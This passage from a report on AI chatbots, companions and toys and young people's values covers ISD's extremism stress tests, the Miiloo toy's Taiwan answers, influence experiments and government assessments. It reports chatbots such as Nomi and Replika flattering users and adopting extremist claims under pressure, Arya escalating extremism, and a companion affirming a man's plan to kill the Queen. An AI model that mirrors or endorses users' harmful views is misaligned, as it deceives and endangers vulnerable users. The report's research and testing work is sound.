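ISD's tests offer the most detailed comparison of companions with general chatbots, though they measured only what the chatbots wrote. Two analysts held separate conversations with each of ten systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject, each analyst played three users: one who was curious, one who already held extremist views and one who wanted to act on them. Each system therefore had 18 conversations of ten prompts each, for a total of 180 conversations and 1,800 replies.

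The analysts scored each reply from 1 (it rejects the harmful idea) to 5 (it endorses or assists harm). A score of 3 means that the reply partly validates the idea. Dukić and colleagues report these results, with scores of 4 or 5 counted as high-risk:

| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies, out of 180 | Change from first to tenth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 | +1.5 |
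| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 | +0.8 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 | – |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 | – |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Arya, from Gab | General, fringe | 4.2 | 162 | 0.0 |

Excluding Arya, the average risk score rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Companions averaged 2.0 and general chatbots 1.5. Nomi and Replika account for about half of the rise, while Claude's score did not change.

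Nomi is the clearest example of mirroring. It sometimes rejected an extremist claim at first but had adopted it by the tenth reply. In a conversation about feminism quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, the user influenced the chatbot, which ended with "I will no longer defend feminism".

Arya, by contrast, gave answers that matched White Christian nationalist ideas on all three subjects. It is offered by Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Arya often added extremist claims that the analysts had not asked for, and when they posed as a user who was only curious, 96.7% of its replies encouraged or escalated the extremist view. A teenager would be much more likely to encounter the maker's politics in Arya, which isn't marketed as a friend, than in Nomi.

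Warmth and agreement did not always go together. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings in 43.3% of its replies, almost as often as Character.ai, and produced no high-risk replies. Nomi acknowledged feelings in only 15.6% of its replies but accepted the user's claims without criticism in almost half. So a companion could presumably comfort a lonely teenager without endorsing everything she says.

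The companions also wrote much shorter replies, averaging 61 words compared with 393 for the general chatbots. A three-sentence reply that ends with a question has little room for the many factual claims that seemed to change minds in the political persuasion trials. If companions do influence their users, it would have to be through approval, familiarity or repetition, which those trials barely tested.

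The comparison between companions and general chatbots is less reliable than the scores suggest. The analysts set up the companions as friends who were "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal", among other traits, and a chatbot playing such a friend is likely to agree more. The study also included only three companions, and one of them, Nomi, produced 22 of their 33 high-risk replies. Gemini, a general chatbot, produced more than the other two companions, Replika and Character.ai, combined. Dukić and colleagues urge caution because they tested so few systems.

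The rise over ten replies may partly reflect the testers' behaviour. Only the first two prompts in each conversation were standard. After that, the testers followed a loose script and could press harder wherever a chatbot showed signs of accepting a harmful idea. Real users might do the same or change the subject. Researchers could send the same ten prompts to every system to separate changes in the chatbot's replies over time from the effect of the testers' pressure.

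No children took part. The testers were professional analysts playing extremists, and nobody measured the analysts' own beliefs. The scores show what a determined user can get a companion to write, but not whether a fourteen-year-old with a vague grievance would steer a conversation that way or believe what the companion wrote.

### Large effects on a few people

Average effects could miss harm to a small number of users. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on radicalisation and divides the process into four stages: exposure to extreme ideas, reinforcement, absorption into a group, and violence. The researchers place companions mainly in the third stage, where constant approval may satisfy a lonely person's need to belong. They argue that violent extremism is so rare that a technology could leave the average user unchanged and still be dangerous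 for a few.

Dukić and colleagues' main example is a young man in Britain who exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika character called Sarai and planned to kill the Queen. They say he came to believe that Sarai was an angelic being guiding his destiny. The chatbot affirmed his fantasies without explicitly advocating terrorism. One case can't show what he would have done without the chatbot, and nothing suggests that the plan came from Replika's makers.

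Kunst and colleagues consider it well established that chatbots tend to affirm their users and that this can make political attitudes more extreme, but they say the evidence for a path to violence over longer periods is mostly anecdotal. Milan Obaidi, who worked on the review, said in a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2026) that AI "does not create radicalisation out of the blue". GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, likewise sees no reason to assume that talking to murderer-themed chatbots leads directly to committing violence, and compares the fear to older worries about violent video games.

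The argument about averages applies to ordinary values too. If one teenager in fifty adopted a companion's outlook completely and the rest ignored it, the average effect in a trial would be close to zero. Researchers would have to look at how much individual scores vary, and ask beforehand which participants are lonely or have few people to talk to.

### A toy with a position on Taiwan

The best-documented case of an AI product for children repeating its home government's political positions is Miiloo, a plush toy made by the Chinese company Miriat. In December 2025, NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reported that Miiloo was among the top inexpensive results in an Amazon search for "AI toy for kids". When testers asked whether Taiwan is a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and said that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China. That is an established fact", or something similar.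 When they asked why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a joke that China censors, it called the question "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful".

NBC News wrote that the toy at times indicated it was programmed to reflect Chinese Communist Party values. Qwen produced the same statement in the CEIAS audit, so a toy company such as Miriat could get this answer from the model it uses without writing any such instruction.

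The tests prove that a toy on sale to American families gave these answers. They don't show how often a child would hear them, because the testers chose questions likely to provoke them, and few small children ask about the status of Taiwan. They also don't show that any child believed the toy. ISD's tests don't show whether companion chatbots give similar answers, because ISD tested only one Chinese model, DeepSeek, and didn't ask it about China's politics.

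A young child might well believe Miiloo, at least for a while. Children in the smart-speaker experiment preferred the speaker to a woman unless it gave wrong answers, and a five-year-old can't tell when a toy is wrong about sovereignty. But she may forget the answer by the next week, or hear a different one at school.

Researchers could test this without exposing children to real propaganda. They could invent two countries that both claim an island, let half the children play with a toy that supports one country's claim and half with a toy that never mentions the island, and ask all of them a month later which country the island belongs to.

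## Recommendation feeds, foreign television and school textbooks: measured effects on beliefs

Miiloo told its testers outright that Taiwan belongs to China. A system can also influence people without asserting anything, by choosing what they see. TikTok chooses the next video, and a chatbot chooses what to recommend when a teenager asks which film to watch or where to study. Researchers have tested a TikTok-style feed on thousands of people, but the best evidence on how months or years of exposure affect young people comes from older media such as textbooks, news websites and television.

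### A copy of TikTok

For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans, aged 47 on average, to use it for four minutes. They randomly assigned each person a feed that included real videos by influencers who present China favourably, real videos from Chinese state media such as the broadcaster CGTN, or only non-political videos. Most participants could skip videos, but a fifth had to watch every one. Everyone then rated China on a four-point scale and answered questions about its culture, economy and political system.

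The table shows how far the answers differed from those of people who saw only non-political videos.

| Outcome | Influencers, free to skip | Influencers, no skipping | State media, free to skip | State media, no skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability towards China | +0.21 | +0.17 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| View of its culture | +0.13 | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| View of its economy | +0.23 | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
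| View of its political system | +0.15 | +0.19 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

The last three rows each combine several questions, so their units differ from those in the first row. All the influencer effects were statistically significant. For state media, the only clear effect was the fall in favourability among people who could skip.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the rise of 0.21 would be about 7 points. That is not far below the 9.4-point shift that chatbots instructed to persuade produced in British adults' views on policy issues, although the questions were very different. People who could skip the videos shifted about as much as those who could not.

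The two kinds of video differed in content as well as source. The most effective influencer videos included a travel guide to Chengdu and a look at a family-friendly electric car. The state media videos that most harmed China's image included a speech by its ambassador and footage of Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. Incerti and colleagues therefore can't tell whether viewers objected to the state broadcaster or to what it showed. Showing the same video under two different account names would help settle this.

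The researchers asked their questions straight after the four minutes, so the results don't show how long the effects last. The videos also didn't change how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen Square. Effects varied little with age, but participants under 30 watched 19% of the average influencer video, compared with 32% among older participants.

Such videos are also much rarer on the real TikTok than in the experiment. Incerti and colleagues classed only 204 of 23,442 accounts that had used the tag #China as pro-China influencers, and they describe these influencers' videos as relatively rare in users' feeds. The effect on a typical user is therefore probably far smaller than the one in the table, although about a tenth of the influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views.

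The copy picked videos at random, so the experiment doesn't test TikTok's own algorithm. Incerti and colleagues cite a study in which YouTube's recommendation algorithm had only limited effects on policy attitudes, and another that found no discernible effect from a Russian influence campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election. The content of a feed can evidently change opinions, but some feeds have little or no measurable effect.

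### What chatbots recommend

A chatbot that recommends a product picks a few names out of thousands, and the user rarely learns what it left out. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and GPT models strongly favoured American brands and cities, with odds ratios close to or above 7 to 1 in every comparison. DeepSeek also favoured them, but less strongly.

A model's origin seems to matter more for brands than it did for general moral questions. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) used 1,909 questions in English and found that Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of the relevant answers, compared with 31.2% for other models. Chinese models also named Western brands slightly more often (81.3% against 72.1%), so they were adding Chinese brands rather than replacing Western ones.

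Models could produce these results without favoring any country, because they may pick the names that appear most often in their training text. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested this with lists of ten skincare products that differed only in name. One name belonged to a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the researchers had invented the other nine. Picking at random would have selected the real brand about 10% of the time, but all three models tested picked it every time, in both English and Chinese. If models favor names that are common in their training text, they will recommend brands from countries with little text online less often, even when the developer has no wish to promote its own country's brands.

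*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an older audit, likewise found that models associated positive qualities more with global brands than with local ones. The models also disproportionately recommended luxury gifts for people in high-income countries, which is closer to stereotyping the user than to preferring a brand.

Films and music show a similar pattern. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025), Andre, Dyer and colleagues gave small open models a list of 500 films and asked them to choose 20 for a user. When the request didn't mention the user's background, 91.3% of the chosen films were Western. The list was made up of IMDb's highest-rated films, so it was probably mostly Western already. In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025), American and other Western artists dominated the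 models' "Top 100" lists, and asking in Chinese hardly changed this.

Andre and colleagues also tested university recommendations, which could matter more to the Indian student than a film. They compared the 20 universities a model chose for a user with a stated characteristic, such as gender or nationality, with the 20 it chose for a user with none stated. One version of Google's Gemma had an average difference score of 0.55, which means the two lists had about 12 universities in common. For songs, the lists shared about 17 of the 20. Some of the difference may be random, but a few words about the user seem to change the universities more than the songs.

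Some kinds of recommendation don't favour rich countries. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese model GLM for important papers in fields such as machine learning. The share of recommended authors from developing countries was slightly higher than in reality, though the difference could have been due to chance.

Of the things AI systems recommend, news sources are the most likely to affect political beliefs, and their political lean varies. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), between 73% and 85% of the news citations from OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's search systems went to centrist outlets, and nearly all the rest went to left-leaning ones. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found a rightward lean in an Icelandic public information service. When the service searched the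 web, 57% of its citations of well-known Icelandic outlets went to those with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The cause could be technical rather than political, but a pupil relying on these answers would still have seen no links to RÚV.

No known study has tested whether any of these choices changes what users believe. A teenager might pick up values from an American film that a chatbot recommends, but she might have watched one anyway, because streaming services also promote American films. Researchers could adapt the TikTok experiment by randomly assigning teenagers to chatbots that recommend either mostly local or mostly foreign films and news, then asking them about their beliefs after several months.

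### New politics textbooks in China

School textbooks reach pupils over a long period of adolescence, unlike the chatbots in the experiments. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new politics curriculum for the last three years of secondary school, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' political outlook. According to slides by Yuchtman (2023), who worked on a study of the reform, one of the textbook's authors expected it to "influence an entire generation of young people".

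Almost every province replaced the same old textbook with the same new one, but they did so in different years. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this timing to separate the effect of the textbook from other changes. Suppose that approval of the government is 0.3 points higher among the first pupils to use the new book in one province than among the pupils a year ahead of them. If approval rises by only 0.1 points between the same two year groups in a province that still uses the old book, the estimated effect is

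0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both provinces equally, such as national news, but not the effect of a change that happened only in the first province that year.

Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Peking University students who had grown up in different provinces. Those who had studied the new curriculum viewed China's governance more favourably, had different views about democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. In many areas, their attitudes had moved as the government intended. Evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed.

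These students had already left school, so the effects outlasted the lessons. But they had been admitted to one of China's most selective universities, partly by doing well in an entrance exam that covered this material. Pupils who paid less attention in class may have changed less. The study also compares two official textbooks, so it measures the effect of the new content rather than of political education as a whole.

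### Uncensored internet for Beijing students

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether students in the same system would change their minds if they could read foreign news. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and excluded from the experiment 331 who already used tools to get around China's internet censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the others free access to such a tool for 18 months.

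Access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of these students never activated the tool, and fewer than 5% of active users regularly read foreign news. Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit blocked news sites. Newsletters describing the sites had no visible effect, but students responded to four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the students in this group later paid to keep their access.

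By the end, the students with both access and encouragement differed from the others in several ways:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quiz on seven censored news events | 0.9 more correct answers |
| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 1.58 points lower |
| Plans to apply to a foreign graduate school | 13.5 percentage points more common |

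Another group received the encouragement without the tool, and their attitudes hardly changed. The effect therefore came from what students read rather than from hearing researchers praise foreign newspapers. The new information did not always make students more accurate, and their forecasts for the American economy became too optimistic.

Chen and Yang also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people without an attitude who adopt it because of what they read. For example, if 60% of students trust the government at first and reading foreign news lowers that figure by 27 percentage points, the rate is 27 / 60 = 45%. The median rate in the experiment was 44.8%. Chen and Yang report that this is higher than the rate for the Chinese textbooks among similar students.

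Many students were still reading foreign news shortly before the final survey, so the 18-month results show that an effect can last while exposure continues, but not how much of it would remain a year after someone stopped reading.

### West German television

Before 1990, most East Germans could watch West German television, whose broadcasters reported freely on both countries. People in the Dresden district mostly could not, because hills and distance blocked the signal. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception in *Opium for the Masses* to estimate how foreign television affected support for the communist government. Their data came from a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, taken in the year before the Berlin Wall fell.

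About 98% of respondents in the other districts watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in the Dresden district. Comparing the areas directly would understate the effect, because some people around Dresden watched too. In its simplest form, the calculation is therefore

effect = difference in support between the areas / difference in the share who watched.

The share of people who watched differed by about 66 percentage points between the areas. The estimated effect of watching on responses to the statement "I feel closely attached to East Germany" was 0.22 points on a four-point scale, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.14 points between the areas.

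Western television made East Germans more supportive of their communist government. After allowing for characteristics such as age and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimated an increase of 0.19 to 0.26 points on three questions about the regime. Their main explanation is that entertainment may have made life under the regime easier to bear. Television raised viewers' satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Viewers also seemed to feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but this difference was not statistically significant.

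A simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers would have missed these effects, since viewers were, if anything, slightly less supportive of the regime. People who already disliked the government were probably keener to watch. Surveys of chatbot users could show an effect in the wrong direction for the same reason.

The study's main weakness is that nearly all the people without reception lived in one district, Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller found that it resembled the other districts in housing, pollution, employment and its votes in 1946, but it could still have differed in some way they did not measure. Kern later compared counties with and without reception during the protests of 1989. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011), he found no support for the common view that West German television helped the protests spread.

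Elasmar and Hunter combined many studies of cross-border television and found very weak effects on viewers overall. They add that even these may partly reflect who chooses to watch foreign programmes. Elasmar (1993) had earlier judged such studies too few and too varied to support a firm conclusion. A weak average can also hide opposite effects, for example if foreign television made some viewers more content and others less so.

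### Three conditions that differed

The results differ partly because of who chose the content, whether its source was visible, and whether school, family or other media contradicted it. No study varied all three conditions separately, so the comparison below is an interpretation.

| Channel | Who chose the content | Visible source | What contradicted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer videos | The feed, though most viewers could skip | An individual | Not measured | More favourable to China |
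| State media videos | The feed, though most viewers could skip | Usually a state broadcaster | Not measured | Less favourable to China |
| Politics textbooks | The government | The government | Very little at school | Closer to the government's aims |
| Uncensored internet | Students, after encouragement | A foreign newspaper | Domestic media, often by silence | More critical of the government |
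| West German television | Viewers, mostly for entertainment | A foreign broadcaster | Official ideology | More supportive of the government |

#### Who chooses the content

Teenagers mostly use chatbots for their own purposes, much as East Germans watched West German television for entertainment. The Beijing experiment suggests that access to a different view of the world is not enough to make young people look for it.

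That is less reassuring when a teenager asks a chatbot about something political or personal. The Beijing students had to visit a separate website to read an unfamiliar account of events, while a chatbot includes its account in the answer to her question. This makes a chatbot closer to a feed, because it can show users material they did not choose to read, as when Kimi answered a question about Australia with a statement about Chinese policy.

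This could make some content more effective than it would be on television. Incerti and colleagues cite research by Egami and colleagues, which found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it. A chatbot could deliver similar material to those people.

The textbook result applies less well to chatbots. Chinese pupils had to learn the material for an exam that helped decide whether they got into university. But teenagers aren't tested on a chatbot's tendency to favor independence over family duty, and they can stop using it when they get bored.

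#### Whether the source is visible

The state media videos in the TikTok experiment had a visible source but also less appealing content, so the experiment doesn't prove that people resist propaganda when they can see where it comes from. A visible foreign source doesn't always put people off, since the Beijing students came to trust foreign news outlets more after reading one.

Someone who distrusts CGTN can scroll past a video with its logo, but she can't do the same with official wording that a model learned in training, because the chatbot's answer doesn't show where the wording came from. If recognising the source protects people, chatbots remove much of that protection, and the influencer videos are a better guide to the effect of chatbots than the state media videos.

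A user can still see which company made the chatbot, so she may doubt DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan, but the company's name gives her no similar reason to doubt ChatGPT's answers in Chinese. Chatbots that search the web often list their sources, which helps only partly. A reader of the Icelandic service could see which newspapers it had used, but would have had to notice for herself that RÚV was missing.

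#### Whether anyone disagrees

The new textbooks met little opposition at school, where the teaching and the exam supported their message. A foreign-built chatbot has less support when it advises the Indian student to follow her own wishes, because her parents, relatives and perhaps her teachers may all disagree. The effect measured in the textbook study is therefore probably larger than a chatbot could have on a subject that families discuss openly.

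In Beijing, foreign news had a much larger effect on students whose parents were not members of the Communist Party and on those from poorer families. Chen and Yang suggest that these students had fewer other ways to get uncensored information, so more of what they read was new to them. Chatbots may likewise have more influence on teenagers who ask them about things they discuss with nobody else. But students who were already well informed also changed their views, so people who have heard other accounts can still be influenced.

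Friends may also reinforce or contradict what a person learns. When one Beijing student read foreign news and learned about a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Everyone in a Chinese classroom had the same textbook, so pupils could reinforce what each had learned. Chatbot users get their own answers in private, so they have less to share, although a popular model may give millions of teenagers similar advice.

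A chatbot would be much more comparable to a textbook if schools used it in lessons and tested pupils on what it taught. If regions introduced the same chatbot in their schools in different years, researchers could also repeat the Chinese study by comparing successive year groups in each region to see whether pupils' values changed after the chatbot was introduced.

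## How governments assess and answer the risk to national culture

Some governments already treat foreign chatbots as a danger to national culture or national security. Most of their assessments test what models write. None of the assessments described below measured whether anyone's values had changed, so officials have had to guess how much a model's leanings affect its users.

### What cultural security means

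Cultural security means protecting a society's language, values and shared history from unwanted outside influence. People who use the term treat this protection as a matter of state security. Their fears vary from place to place.

China's "comprehensive national security concept" covers cultural security as well as the environment and, most recently, AI, according to Colville, Yang and colleagues in *Guided Intelligence*. Mo (2024), in *Challenge and Response of the Large Language Model to National Security*, lists cultural security, data security and social stability among the things that language models put at risk. Much of the Chinese discussion of cultural security concerns ideological security, which means keeping the Communist Party's account of politics and history dominant. In the Chinese text of a 2025 safety framework, the country's internet regulator warns that illegal content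 from models could threaten "ideological security". Colville and colleagues note that the English version omits the phrase.

Small states often worry about being overlooked. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours, a region with hundreds of languages. Taiwan shares this worry and also fears Beijing. In *Is AI Quietly Undermining Taiwanese Identity?*, Pappano suggests that everyday chatbot use could weaken an important marker of Taiwanese identity, while Taiwan's security services are more concerned with propaganda.

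The European assessments are about "foreign information manipulation and interference", or attempts by other states to mislead the public. They mostly concern attitudes and factual beliefs, such as who is to blame for the war in Ukraine, rather than values. If a teenager learned from ChatGPT to put her own wishes before her family's, a Chinese official might call it a security problem, but an Estonian intelligence report probably wouldn't cover it.

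### European tests of Chinese models

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works to protect the country from foreign disinformation, funded *Guided Intelligence*. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign but built on Chinese models. They asked in several languages about subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and religion, and repeated a question three times if they doubted the first answer.

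They looked for two kinds of slant. "Hard propaganda" is a short, firm statement of Beijing's position, usually with official slogans. "Soft propaganda" looks like an ordinary answer but plays down criticism or presents it as mere opinion. No company's models were completely free of both. The slant also varied with language in ways that would be hard to predict. When asked about Xinjiang in English, Qwen3 aggressively defended China's actions there, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

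Hard propaganda is easy to recognise, but identifying soft propaganda depends on the reader's judgement, and this qualitative study did not score answers numerically. One of its techniques is also weaker than it looks, because models are trained to continue text. The researchers wrote the opening of Qwen3's reasoning themselves, including a statement that it had to remember its training on what to say about China and do the following in every answer. Qwen3 then produced a list that began with keeping the answer positive. Colville and colleagues treat the list as evidence of how the model was instructed, but Qwen3 might have produced a similar list about France, which they could easily have checked.

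The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service tested only DeepSeek for *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of its 2026 report. It gives examples of questions about Estonia and Ukraine. DeepSeek often refused to discuss a Chinese ambassador's 2023 remark that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law. When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, it devoted about 80% of its answer to China's official position, although the question didn't mention China. In an answer about the Donbas, it wrote "we believe" when giving Beijing's view.

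The Service found that DeepSeek was fairly neutral about older events, such as Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991, and more evasive about recent ones. This could be due to political control, but a model also has less text about recent events to learn from. The Service doesn't report how many questions it asked or how often each answer appeared, so its examples show that DeepSeek can give such answers but not how common they are.

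It also concludes that Beijing aims to instil a distorted view of the world in Western countries. The model's answers alone can't establish that aim, because a company that trained its model to satisfy censors at home and then released it abroad could produce the same answers without trying to influence Estonians. The result for a pupil in Tallinn would be the same either way, but a government might respond differently to a deliberate campaign than to a side effect.

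CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, groups these two assessments with an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome. All three concern Chinese models, but the problem is not limited to those models. Colville and colleagues cite a test of four widely used chatbots in which about a fifth of the answers on Ukraine contained propaganda from sources tied to the Russian state.

### Taiwan's inspection

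In 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected the security and output of five Chinese apps, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao (Focus Taiwan, 2025). The bureau found violations of users' communication security and warned the public about disinformation. It also found historical bias and propaganda in favour of the Chinese Communist Party (Taipei Times, 2025). Government agencies may not use Chinese AI apps (Taipei Times, 2025).

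The ban responds to concerns about both privacy and propaganda, so it is hard to interpret as a judgement on cultural influence. If an app sends civil servants' messages abroad, that is a good reason to ban it even if nobody believes what it writes. The ban also doesn't apply to teenagers' own phones.

### Chinese assessments of Western models

Chinese writers make a similar accusation against ChatGPT. *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China* describes a study that questioned ChatGPT using terms associated with "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and found negative narratives about authoritarianism, human rights and threats in its answers. The study concluded that ChatGPT had become an agent of American and Western ideology. It also argued that ChatGPT hides its position by presenting arguments on both sides before summing up.

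By that standard, almost any discussion of human rights in China would count as bias. The Estonian Service's method has a milder version of the same problem because it uses Western models' answers for comparison. Both sides may be right that the other's models are slanted, but neither method would be good at finding a slant in a model that its assessors share.

Other Chinese papers are about students. *Application, Challenges and Strategies of ChatGPT in Ideological and Political Education in Universities* warns that Western countries might use ChatGPT for ideological infiltration and hostile propaganda. *The Influence of Generative AI on the Youth's Spiritual Life* links the technology to an influx of Western culture. In *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, Li, Huang and Gu (2024) of China's National University of Defense Technology describe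 four ways values could spread through ChatGPT. One is for the model to present itself as weak or fallible, which they think makes the influence harder to notice. All three papers argue about what could happen, without testing students.

Jiang and Zheng (2026), two members of Peking University's Party administration, make the most detailed argument in *Governing Online Ideological Education at Universities in Light of the Risks of AI's “Emotional Value”*. They observe that students use AI as a confidant and even a guide to life because it replies immediately and requires no patience in return. They see two dangers to students' values. A model may give an answer about history that sounds neutral but reflects the leanings of its training text. It may also flatter a student who already holds extreme views, making it harder for teachers to bring the student back to mainstream values.

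The second danger has some experimental support, since agreeable chatbots have made adults' political views more extreme. But they would presumably do the same to a young nationalist's views. Jiang and Zheng begin with the boom in DeepSeek and other Chinese models rather than blaming only foreign companies. They argue that technical filters can't remove every unwanted idea from a general-purpose model.

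Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 927 Chinese university students for *Characteristics, Group Differences and Potential Problems of University Students' Use of Generative AI*. The students used AI most often for research, followed by coursework, daily life, and applications for jobs or further study. These fears apply less to much of that use because it gives a model little chance to express a value, although a student choosing a career might well ask for advice.

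| Assessment | What the assessors did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Colville and colleagues | Questioned models linked to ten companies, in several languages | Outputs |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | Asked DeepSeek about Estonia, Ukraine and China | Outputs |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | Inspected five Chinese apps | Outputs and app security |
| The Chinese study of ChatGPT | Analysed answers about China's political system | Outputs |
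| Jiang and Zheng | Argued from political theory and university practice | Nothing |
| Yu and colleagues | Surveyed 927 students | Use |

Colville and colleagues report that in the first half of 2025, 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used one of Alibaba's Qwen models as their base. This figure measures developers' choices rather than teenagers' exposure, since a developer may download Qwen for a task such as searching legal documents. Colville and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell how users will react to answers that mix facts with propaganda, since some may accept both and others may reject both.

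### A rough estimate of average influence

A simple multiplication shows what officials would need to know. Suppose that 60% of a country's young people use a certain model, and that a tenth of those users discuss values with it. Suppose also that these discussions move each of them by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and that 40% of the shift lasts. The average lasting shift among all young people is then

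0.6 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.096, or about 0.1 point.

This is only an illustration. The last figure is close to the share of a chatbot's effect on political attitudes that remained after a month in one of the persuasion trials, and the other three are guesses. In the experiment that measured values, nearly all of the shift disappeared within minutes. If that is typical, the true answer is close to zero.

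An average change of 0.1 point would be almost impossible to detect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect size would be 0.004, and researchers would need nearly a million people in each of two groups to detect it reliably. A national survey could therefore show no change even if the model had influenced people.

The average also doesn't show who changes. In this example, only 6% of young people discuss values with the model, and each of them shifts by 1.6 points. A programme aimed at all pupils would spend most of its money on young people who don't discuss values with the model.

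#### Repetition

The calculation treats all of a user's discussions as a single event. If she instead has a similar discussion each time the accumulated shift fades to 40% of its size, her lasting shift settles at 4 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 2.7 points, and the national average rises to 0.16 points. If she has one each time the shift fades to 80%, her lasting shift settles at 16 points and the national average is almost 1 point, ten times the original estimate.

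The second result is probably unrealistic, because her view would have less room to shift as it approached the model's, and she may have already heard every argument in a fourth conversation about independence.

#### A common direction

People influence one another all the time, and much of that influence cancels out, as when one uncle recommends engineering and another recommends art. If one chatbot moved half of young users 4 points towards family duty and another moved the other half 4 points towards independence, individuals would change but the national average would not.

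A single popular model has no opposing model to offset its influence, and audits suggest that models from different companies often lean the same way on moral questions. A small influence in one direction could therefore affect many people. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of the scale, with the same standard deviation of 25, a shift of 0.1 point moves about 0.16% of people across the midpoint, or about 16,000 in a country with 10 million young people. This hardly matters on most subjects, but it could decide a very close referendum.

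#### Influence among friends

A teenager who changes her mind may persuade her friends. If each point of change in one person leads to a total of 0.3 points among her friends, and they pass on their own change at the same rate, the direct effect of 0.096 points would grow to 0.096 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.14 points. Some spread seems realistic, because students in the Beijing experiment with uncensored internet told their roommates about censored news.

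Friends can also reduce the original effect. A girl who comes home with a new view of marriage may drop it after her friends tease her for a week.

The multiplication also leaves out what the model replaces. A teenager without a chatbot would still ask someone or search the web, and those answers have leanings too. The relevant measure for policy is the difference between the chatbot's influence and the influence those sources would have had.

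### China's rules on what models may express

China has acted without such measurements. Its main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to "adhere to core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, freedom and the rule of law. It also requires them to prevent content that damages the national image or undermines national unity, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. In practice, providers remove politically sensitive text from the training data and block prohibited answers.

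In China, a company must register its model with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. According to Colville and colleagues, it must submit its rules for labelling data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. A national standard sets out 31 criteria for a model's outputs. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cautions that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

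The rules protect the state's political positions more clearly than they protect Chinese culture. On everyday moral questions, Chinese models' answers are still closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion. A regulator can list forbidden statements about Taiwan, but it would be much harder to write a keyword list that makes a model's answers give family duty as much weight as the average Chinese person does.

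New rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 deal with companions. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the main provisions for minors:

- Companies may not offer any minor a virtual partner or virtual family member.
- Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for other companion services.
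- Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with options such as time limits and regular reminders of reality.
- Parents can view a summary of their child's use, receive safety alerts and block particular characters.

Companies must not flatter users of any age so much that the users become dependent or their real relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, companies must also remind users how long they have been talking. Fines are modest, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service.

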